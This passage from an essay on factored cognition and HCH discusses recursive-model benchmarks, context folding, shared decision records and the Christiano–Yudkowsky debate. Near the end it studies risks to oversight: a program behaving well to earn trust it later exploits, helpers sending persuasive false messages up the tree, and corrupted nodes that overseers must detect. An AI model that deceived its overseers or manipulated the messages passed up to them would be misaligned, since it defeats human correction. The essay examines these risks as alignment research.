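| GPT-5 reads repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model without helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model with one level of helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
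| Recursive model with up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they were far too long for its context. Storing them outside the model solved most of that problem, and helpers added only a few points. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file did slightly better still. So when the answer is in a few places and it's clear what to look for, access to the text seems to matter much more than splitting the question.

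OOLONG-Pairs inputs, by contrast, fit easily into GPT-5's context, but the model still scored almost zero when it read them directly because it couldn't reliably work through so many pairs. Using programs and helpers improved its score a lot. This is encouraging for evidence that matters only in combination, since a program could send every pair of the council's documents to a helper. However, the questions in OOLONG-Pairs specify which relation between entries to look for, while the council's parent node would have to use a much vaguer question, such as whether two documents together affect the plan.

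The results were less clear with the open model Qwen3-Coder. Adding one level of helpers raised its OOLONG score from 43.5 to 48.0 but lowered its score on code from 66.0 to 56.0. Helpers also raised GPT-5's average cost per question on OOLONG, from $0.14 when it read the input directly to $0.43 with one level of helpers and $1.10 with two. The standard deviation with two levels was $3.25, so a few runs must have been very expensive.

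A later independent test, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), found that the method can lower scores. DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 both scored 100% on a simple test of finding one item in a long text. When run as recursive models, they scored 85% and 90% with one level of helpers, and 70% and 90% with two. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 to 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek rose from 0 to 42.1 with one level but reached only 33.7 with two. DeepSeek's gain is hard to interpret because it started from 0 on a task that Kimi K2 could do by reading the text directly. When a model can already use the whole input, making it fetch pieces seems to add chances for error.

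Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a larger model working in this way. Its scores improved by a median of 28.3% across the four tests. They trained it only to manage the input and start helper calls, because they consider a helper's job roughly the same as ordinary question answering. This assumption is reasonable when each helper classifies an entry in a list, but less so when the right answer depends on how the parent will use it.

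### Branches that share the earlier context

Another approach is to let each branch read everything the parent has read. Yan similarly advised people building coding agents to let subagents see the full record of earlier work. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed a version that keeps the agent's context short. The agent works in a main thread and can start a branch for a subtask. The branch sees the main thread up to that point. When the branch finishes, it returns a message to the main thread, and the system removes the branch's other steps from the agent's context.

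Sun and colleagues tested this on 150 research questions and 500 software problems, using the model Seed-OSS-36B. With folding, the agent could hold 32,768 tokens at a time and start up to ten branches. They compared this with an agent that kept everything in one context ten times as long, and with an agent that summarised its work whenever its context was full. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

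| Method | Research, before training | Research, after training | Software, before training | Software, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long context | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Repeated summaries | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Before training, folding did worse than one long context on both research and software tasks. After training, it was 8 points ahead on research (12 of 150 questions) but only 0.6 points ahead on software (three of 500 problems). The folding agent also received special training that the other two did not. With the same training as the others, it scored 56.7% on research and 56.4% on software, so most of its advantage came from learning when to branch and return.

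In the bus example, a branch in this system would know the root question, the budget and every decision in the main thread. The branches also run one at a time, so two of them can't choose a charging method at the same moment. But a branch that prices the buses might return "40 million" without mentioning that this assumes depot charging. The next branch would have to guess which charging method the price assumes, since the text that contained the assumption is gone.

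The special training could also discourage a branch from looking for hidden dependencies. When Sun and colleagues rewarded agents only for solving the whole task, the agents often finished a subtask and then carried on with later work in the same branch. So they had another model judge whether each branch had gone beyond its instructions, and penalised those that had. This keeps branches short, but it might also penalise a branch that was told to read the grid operator's letter and went on to look up the chargers.

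### What restored context costs

Giving every branch the same background means that the tree reads it many times. Suppose there are n branches and c words of shared background. If each branch receives a copy, the branches together read n × c extra words. With pointers, each branch reads a list of d words and opens a fraction f of the background, for a total of

n × (d + f × c)

With ten branches and 20,000 words of background, copying everything into each branch means the branches read 200,000 words in total. If each branch instead reads a 200-word list of pointers and opens a tenth of the background, the total falls to 22,000. But if every branch has to open everything, the total is 202,000, slightly more than with copying.

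Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, measured the effect of this repetition. They gave agents "skill packages", folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. An agent could load the instructions into its own context, or start a subagent that read them in a new context and returned only its result. With stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, subagents reduced the longest context in over 80% of tasks. But the agents used substantially more tokens in total, partly because the main agent had to repeat information it already had.

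Whether subagents helped depended on the packages. The original ones, written by people, rarely specified what a subagent needed or what it should return, and loading their instructions into the main context worked at least as well as using subagents. Piriyakulkij and colleagues then created packages with step-by-step instructions and explicit contracts for inputs and outputs. With these, subagents did better, especially for smaller models. Performance also declined less with subagents when the researchers added descriptions of irrelevant tools to the context.

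However, the contracts were written with hindsight. The researchers had agents attempt 87 tasks, created new packages for 64 of them from successful attempts, and then ran the comparison on those same 64. Someone who writes a contract after seeing a solution knows which inputs mattered, but the parent in a new tree has to guess. The new packages also differed from the originals in content, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the contracts alone.

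Extra context also makes a step harder to check. A judge can check a product of two numbers by reading one line. If the node had 20,000 words of background, the judge may not know which parts affected the answer. Pointers make this easier, because the program can record which ones the node opened, and the judge can read the same texts. But if a node replies that it found no obstacle, the judge also has to consider whether it should have opened something else.

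Shared context can also spread bias. In the 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, isolating the subquestions more than halved the harm from a user's wrong suggestion, but a node that opens the root question is exposed to that suggestion again. A mistake in a shared text can also reach every branch that reads it, whereas in an isolated tree it might affect only one. And a longer text leaves more room for wording that misleads or manipulates the reader. Ought saw this as one reason to keep messages short, although it thought they should probably be somewhat longer than in its own examples.

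### Knowing when to look

A pointer helps only if a node opens it. Suppose the parent gives the letter and the data sheet to different helpers, asks each whether its document reveals an obstacle, and includes pointers to all the other documents. The letter mentions no problem, so its reader has little reason to look further. If each helper has a 30% chance of opening the other's document, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them reads both is

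1 − 0.7² = 0.51

That helper would still have to notice the connection. In the experiment with planted conflicts in business documents, single agents flagged less than a third of the conflicts when they had read both sides.

The parent can make other nodes more likely to open the pointers they need by describing what each one leads to. A label such as "charger data sheet, including power draw" might prompt the reader of the letter to open the data sheet. But whoever writes the label has to guess what other nodes will need, and someone who thinks of the data sheet as a source of prices will write a label about prices.

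Pointers also don't ensure that two branches make the same choice. If the documents describe both depot and roadside charging, the helper pricing buses and the helper pricing equipment can read all of them and still choose different methods. A pointer to the other helper's workspace may not solve this, because in Christiano's version of the design the text behind a pointer never changes. A pointer created before the other helper has chosen a method will never show the choice. The helper could wait for the other's answer, but then the branches would no longer work in parallel.

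A shared record of decisions deals with this problem more directly. The parent sets up a list that every branch can read and add to, with entries such as "All costs assume depot charging." A branch checks the list before making a choice and records the choice before relying on it. Two branches might check at the same moment, find no entry and choose differently, so the parent should also say who makes each decision. Even then, branches may check too late, as the parallel coding agents often did with their messages. The list also needs a way to mark entries that no longer apply, because agents can follow outdated conclusions they inherit. A helper that doesn't realise it has made a choice won't record it.

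A helper can also ask the parent a question. In Christiano's design, for example, a helper that runs out of budget can ask for more and explain why. In strong HCH, the parent can answer the same helper, who remembers the work so far, instead of briefing a new one. One objection is that a parent might keep consulting a single capable helper and stop splitting the question. The helper would then have plenty of context, but its reasoning would be as hard to check as that of any other model working alone.

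### Which remedy repairs which loss

The table compares the four remedies, assuming that the nodes are competent and honest.

| Remedy | Meaning of terms | Purpose of the answer | Shared constraints and choices | Evidence that matters in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers | Restored if the node suspects an ambiguity | Restored if the node opens the root question | Constraints, if the node opens them, but not choices other branches are still making | Available if one node opens both texts |
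| Copied context | Restored if the copy includes the definitions | Restored | Constraints, and choices that someone has already made and stated | Available if the copy includes both texts, but easy to overlook |
| Questions to the parent | Restored if the helper asks | Restored if the helper asks | Restored if the parent decides and tells every branch | Rarely restored, because the helper doesn't know what to ask |
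| Shared record of decisions | Restored for terms that someone has defined | Restored if the parent records it | Restored if branches record choices before relying on them | Restored only if helpers also record facts that seem unimportant |

The remedies can work together. The council's root question is a single sentence, so copying it into every brief adds little length and restores the purpose and the budget limit. The isolated helper whose task is to report a published list price doesn't need the question, and leaving it out keeps any hint in it from influencing the answer. The documents are long, so pointers suit them better than copies. The definition of "the buses" and the charging method belong in the shared record, where every branch can find the same version.

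The record can also help with the budget. If the branch pricing buses enters 40 million, the others can see that 20 million remains. But this favours whichever branch writes first, so someone who can see all three costs still has to decide where to save.

Evidence that matters only in combination is the hardest to recover, because all four remedies depend on somebody noticing that two facts are related. The parent could assign a node to look for such relations, with pointers to all the documents and a copy of the root question. That node would be more likely to notice a connection than the reader of the letter, because it would be looking for one. It would also have to read much more than the other nodes, and if the documents are too long for one context, it would have to divide them among its own helpers.

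## Can a tree of questions understand something that none of its nodes understands?

If the council's documents are too long for any one node, nobody in the tree reads the whole case for the final answer. The tree may still get the answer right. People disagree about whether it can also understand why the answer is right, partly because they mean different things by this. They may be claiming that:

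- the tree gives right answers that no node could give alone
- the tree holds an explanation that no node holds
- an overseer who sees only individual nodes can tell that the explanation is sound

A tree can give right answers without holding an explanation, and it can hold an explanation that no overseer is able to check.

### From long multiplication to new concepts

Long multiplication is an easy case. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000 products of single digits, plus many additions. At five seconds each, the products alone would take about 14 hours, so a node with 15 minutes couldn't finish. A tree can do it with nodes that know only their times tables and how to add.

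The method works because (a + b) × c = a × c + b × c. The helpers don't need to know this rule, but anyone can learn it in a few minutes and see why the pieces add up to the right total. One person can therefore understand how the whole tree works, even though it does more work than one person could.

Calculus is harder to split into small tasks. A helper can learn to replace axⁿ with naxⁿ⁻¹, turning 3x² into 6x, without knowing that the result describes the slope of a curve. But somebody had to invent the idea of a slope at a single point, and somebody has to notice when it would help. It is much less obvious that people who know only arithmetic could do either through short, separate tasks.

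Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* illustrates the difference with a puzzle. A street has n houses, numbered in order from 1, and n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers on one side of house x add up to the same total as those on the other. The task is to find n and x. A tree could give each of the roughly 450 possible street lengths to a different helper. The helper given 288 would find that x is 204, and two others could confirm that each side adds up to 20,706.

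The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction, a fraction with further fractions nested inside it, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length, whereas the tree would have to start again for a longer street. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem. Zhu accepts that explicit steps can verify results like Ramanujan's, but sees no reason to expect them to reproduce the intuitions behind those results.

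### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a closed room who receives notes in Chinese and uses a rulebook to compose replies that Chinese speakers find sensible. This person doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. According to the "systems reply", the person is only one component, and the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese.

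A more practical test for a tree of questions is whether its answers change correctly when the facts change. Suppose the council asks what would happen if the grid operator raised the depot's capacity from 4 to 5 megawatts. A tree that holds the explanation can work out that the connection would run 83 chargers at once, still fewer than 100. It can do this even if one node has the letter, another has the data sheet, and a third receives two numbers without knowing what they measure. Searle wouldn't count this ability as understanding, but an experiment can test for it.

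In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018), the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a warning from the Chinese room. He agrees that the room can understand Chinese even if the person inside doesn't. But if the room then orders a meal in Chinese, that person's taste in food doesn't influence the order. Similarly, a tree made of honest and careful people may pursue something that none of them would approve of. This worry depends on the tree understanding something that its nodes don't.

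### Christiano's case for the tree

Christiano's case begins with capability amplification, turning an agent into a stronger one, for example by letting it consult copies of itself. An agent C is reachable from an agent A if a chain of agents leads from A to C in which each is no better than the amplified version of the one before. Ideally, every agent would be reachable from a very weak one. An obstruction is a division of the agents into a weaker and a stronger group, where amplifying a member of the weaker group never produces anything as good as a member of the stronger one. For example, if no team of people who know only arithmetic could match a person who knows calculus, there would be an obstruction between the two.

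In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano sets a demanding standard for the tree. To be universal, it must be better informed than any simpler computation, such as a trained neural network, whatever beliefs an observer might reasonably ascribe to that computation. For example, an observer might infer from a chess program's moves that it believes a certain line of play wins for black.

"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything. Someone who learns that battery prices have risen will raise their estimate of what the buses cost, and the new estimate will be worse if an unknown discount cancels out the rise. Christiano therefore defines it by whom an observer would trust. Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be the estimates of two systems, and 𝔼 the observer's. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every quantity X within fixed limits,

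𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

where Φ is any suitably simple fact about the two sets of estimates. Suppose the tree estimates that the buses cost 40 million and a neural network estimates 45 million. If the tree dominates the network, an observer who learns both figures will expect a cost of about 40 million. The definition depends on who the observer is, because nobody should fully trust a tree that lacks relevant facts they know themselves.

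A tree might dominate a program without having the insight that produced it. Suppose the program searched through many rules and kept one that predicted past data well. Each helper can work out what the rule predicted in one past case, and the parent can combine the results. If the rule gave a probability of 90% to what happened in each of 20 independent cases, and guessing gives 50%, the evidence favours the rule over guessing by a factor of

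(0.9 / 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 127,000

The tree then has good reason to use the rule, and can follow its consequences one step at a time.

Christiano's harder example is a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it, Alice and Bob. An observer could infer a lot about them from the simulation. To do the same, the tree would have to find hypotheses that connect the atoms to people. Christiano suggests searching through possible connections and keeping those that explain further facts. But that search comes close to inventing a new concept, which critics doubt a tree can do.

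The amount of computation required is another difficulty. Christiano assumes that if a tree with budget N could run a program, a tree with budget kN could dominate it, where k is a fairly small fixed number. A reader of Zhu's post objected that working out how a program works may take far more than this. If N is a million steps and k is 100, the tree has 100 million steps. If the work grows with the square of N, the tree needs a trillion steps.

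The helpers also can't use past success to distinguish a rule that is always right from one that is right only where people can check it. Both rules would produce the same record, no matter how many cases the helpers examine. This matters most if the program behaves well to earn trust that it later exploits.

### Does one person ever hold the whole argument?

Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, argues that people ordinarily think by breaking a problem into smaller ones, rather than by holding the whole argument in mind at once. When you multiply 12 by 17 in your head, you probably work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. If you are choosing a present for a friend, you might ask yourself what she has complained about recently. Harth's claim responds to a critic who might say that real understanding requires one mind to hold the whole argument.

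Harth also argues that people learn by hiding complexity, because they can keep only a few things in mind at once. A chess player might study a move for several minutes but then need to remember only that it is terrible. Three programming teams can each write 300,000 lines of a large system, with each team knowing only how its part connects to the others. A good subproblem therefore hides a lot of work behind a short solution. If people can understand a long proof without ever having all of it in mind, then the fact that no node in a tree has all of it doesn't show that the tree fails to understand it.

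Even so, Harth concludes that HCH would probably not be superintelligent, because people who think alone can keep alternating between asking and answering. Each answer improves their understanding, which helps them ask a better question next. In a simple model, every answer increases progress by a fixed share c, so after t questions progress is

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ

Suppose each answer increases a node's progress by 10%, but the node has time for only 20 questions. Its progress ends at about 6.7 times the starting level. A person who thinks alone might gain only 0.01% from each question and still reach the same level after about 19,000 questions. At five seconds each, that takes just over a day, and this person can continue for years.

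The node could ask a helper which question to ask next. But if good questions depend on what someone has already understood, the node first has to explain its understanding to the helper. Harth thinks a lot can be lost when understanding is put into words, especially skills that people learn from many examples. He also suspects that finding the next useful question may be most of the work.

In the model, one possible way out is for each node to leave notes for a fresh copy. If a node multiplies progress by 6.7 and its notes preserve more than about 15% of the result, the next copy starts further ahead than the last one did. If they preserve less, it starts further behind. These figures are invented, but an experiment could measure how much progress notes preserve. The fraction probably varies a lot by subject, since a list of tested solutions is easier to pass on than a feeling for which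 approach is promising.

### Insight that takes more than a day

Yudkowsky's main challenge concerns a concept that takes longer to learn than any helper has. Christiano had asked him to name something a tree couldn't do. Yudkowsky replied by imagining copies of an agent that knows only basic arithmetic and could learn algebra in a day, but runs for at most a day. He asked how such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks.

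Training a network means adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Hessian-free optimization accounts for how the slope of the error changes in different directions, without writing out the full table of second derivatives. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries. A second derivative can be compared to acceleration, but Yudkowsky knows of no everyday metaphor that would let an engineer use Hessian-free optimization without understanding calculus, which is why he chose this example.

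The agents could succeed if each carried out one step of an intelligent program. But Yudkowsky compares such agents to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. They wouldn't understand the program, so they couldn't tell whether it was being used for good or evil. Even if they were free to change symbols, they wouldn't know which changes would help.

Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He thinks harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimization, and he hopes to start with weak agents that do none of those kinds and combine them without introducing any. He agrees that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together. He sees the dispute as being about how far people can divide cognitive work, and he expects even people with little time to converge on good enough answers eventually.

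Experience on engineering projects gives Yudkowsky's view some support. One engineer, discussing factored cognition online, recalled that ten people designing a device had to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understood much of the same material. Sometimes the best way to solve a laser problem was to change an algorithm, but someone who knew only about the laser would have kept trying to fix it. Sometimes the best way to solve a chip problem was to realise that the customer needed something slightly different.

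The one-day limit makes the challenge especially hard. Yudkowsky understood the limit as a way to keep training examples affordable. He thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano would ease the difficulty somewhat, though things could still go wrong. A language model that learned calculus during training also avoids this example, but the same question arises when a problem requires a concept the model hasn't learned.

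### What human organisations suggest

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks companies and bureaucracies already provide evidence on this question. In a 2022 post that he described as deliberately one-sided, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because coordination is difficult. His example is a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows how to write one. He expects that an owner who is also a legal expert would write a much better contract than the two of them would together.

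Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as making goods on an assembly line. But he thinks that a plan for aligning AI by factoring needs almost every problem to divide well, and that a single subproblem can ruin it if people can't split it without missing something crucial. If a project has 100 subproblems, and each independently has a 99% chance of dividing cleanly, all of them do so with probability

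0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

This argument requires a subproblem that is also unavoidable and too large for one node. The tree can still succeed if a node can solve the subproblem without splitting it, or if the parent can solve its own problem without it.

Wei Dai, a researcher who also doubts that HCH would work, thought Wentworth was too confident in his comparison. People in real organisations have conflicting interests, which Dai said cause most of the inefficiency in economists' models of firms and markets. Copies of one person would have far fewer such conflicts, and an idealised tree also has unlimited free labour for coordination. Dai asked why the problems of human organisations should remain once conflicts of interest and limits on labour are gone.

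Wentworth answered that credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a result, is hard even when nobody tries to distort it. He had worked at startups of about 20 people, most of whom had the same aims, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that prices provide information about costs, which a group needs even if all its members want the same thing.

Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about risky activities. They then agreed that anyone could take a risk if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They already trusted each other to be honest, but the price saved them from working out each other's costs. Dai replied that working out those costs may not be a serious problem for a tree with unlimited free helpers.

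Wentworth also warned that persuasive messages could spread up the tree. A helper might ignore its task and report that the person at the root urgently needs to know something else. If the message is convincing, each parent may pass it on, whether or not it is true. Suppose ten of the million helpers in the bottom row of Ought's imagined tree send such messages, and two parents in turn must pass on each message for it to reach the root. If each parent passes on half of the messages it receives, an average of 2.5 reach the root, and if each passes on 1%, the average is 0.001. A larger tree produces more of these messages, and the root tends to receive the most persuasive ones even if every node is honest.

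Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that someone can design an elaborate way of working once and use it for every copy of a model, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if a plan depends on this advantage, researchers should test such procedures on people now.

The experience of organisations therefore gives some reason to expect that dividing hard problems will create difficulties even without conflict. It is weaker evidence that copies with a well-tested procedure must fail. The volunteers in the programming relay, for example, shared a goal but had almost no established way of working.

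### Small nodes or large ones?

A parent could avoid some of these difficulties by giving each node more time and information. But larger nodes are harder to check, as William Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). He distinguishes two kinds of overseer, his term for the person who answers a question with the help of copies.

With high-bandwidth oversight, this person has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as time allows. They can use common sense and notice things that nobody asked about. With low-bandwidth oversight, they can read only messages from a limited set, including the answers to their subquestions, though they can pass on other information without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. According to Saunders, these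 sizes correspond to messages of roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English.

The limit exists because some inputs might corrupt a person, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. A corrupted node could then send harmful messages to others. If each node independently has a one-in-a-million chance of receiving such an input, there is a 63% chance that at least one node in a million-node tree receives one. With short messages, overseers can hope to verify that the person responds sensibly to every possible input.

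Saunders points out that a table with one row for each possible input could then replace the person. Anyone who doubts that a collection of such tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could. At a minute per row, one person would need more than 800 years of full-time work to fill in a table for 10⁸ inputs. The result would be a version of the Chinese room with a table of answers in place of the person. If the tree understands anything, its understanding must come from how the tables work together.

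Dividing work among small nodes also loses knowledge that people can use but not explain. Dai gives the example of translation, where people rely on knowledge that comes to mind when they read a whole sentence. Some of this knowledge may be impossible to break into smaller pieces. Christiano accepts that people limited to small pieces would translate worse, but thinks they could still learn when to trust an outside translator. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he acknowledges that limiting how much people can read prevents them from using know-how that they can apply only to large inputs. A tree built under this limit can't be universal from the perspective of someone who has that know-how.

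Christiano is still optimistic about what small nodes can do. He played three rounds of a game in which two people try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One player might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and support this by saying that two lines at the edge of an ear meet at about 60 degrees. If their disagreement narrows to a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. Christiano believes that the honest player can win quite easily, even though the judge never sees the whole picture. But three rounds are very little evidence, and the players saw the whole picture before they divided the argument, while a tree that starts with only pixels would first have to find the ears.

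Small nodes can also do a bad job of splitting questions about what someone wants. Saunders gives the example "What action does the user want me to take?" A parent might ask what the user values, then ask which action best serves those values. Both subquestions sound reasonable, but if the first answer is slightly wrong, the second will be the action that best serves the wrong values. Dai doubted that a tree could learn in small pieces to remain helpful and keep the user in control. His post on this won $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of Christiano's approach.

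A parent could use large nodes to find an idea and small ones to check it, much as mathematicians verified Ramanujan's results after his death. This works if the idea leads to claims that people can check in small steps. The large nodes would still be exposed to misleading inputs, and the small nodes would check only the ideas they received.

### What would count as evidence?

Harth predicted with 85% confidence that Ought would not manage something equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who didn't know the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. These people could return to earlier helpers and share pointers, as in strong HCH. Before writing his series, he would have said 50 to 60%.

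If a tree regularly solved such exercises and none of its nodes could solve them alone, that would be strong evidence against Harth and Yudkowsky. The researchers would have to rule out a lucky expert and a search through every possible answer. With language models, they would also need a subject that the models hadn't learned in training, such as a newly invented branch of mathematics. Otherwise every node might already have contained the decisive idea.

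The best evidence for the critics would be a limit that adding nodes doesn't remove. Researchers could test for one by keeping the time per node fixed, making the tree larger, and comparing it with one person who is given more and more time. If the tree stopped improving with every strategy they tried while the person kept improving, the nodes would probably be too small. A single failed experiment would be much weaker evidence, because the strategy might have been poor. Christiano offered to run experiments but first wanted to know what Yudkowsky expected to work and not work, so that both sides would have committed to a prediction.

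To test whether the tree holds an explanation, researchers could change a fact after it has answered, or ask it to apply the same idea to a different problem. They could also replace every node with a fresh copy that has only the stored notes. If the tree still adapts correctly, the explanation must be in the notes and the way the nodes use them, rather than in any single node.

Even a tree that passes all these tests might be impossible to check, so testing the overseer requires a different experiment. Researchers could build pairs of trees that are equally accurate on past cases, then give one tree in each pair a hidden flaw that affects only new cases. Overseers would examine individual nodes and say which tree they trust. If they did no better than chance, their approval would be no reason to trust a tree's explanation.
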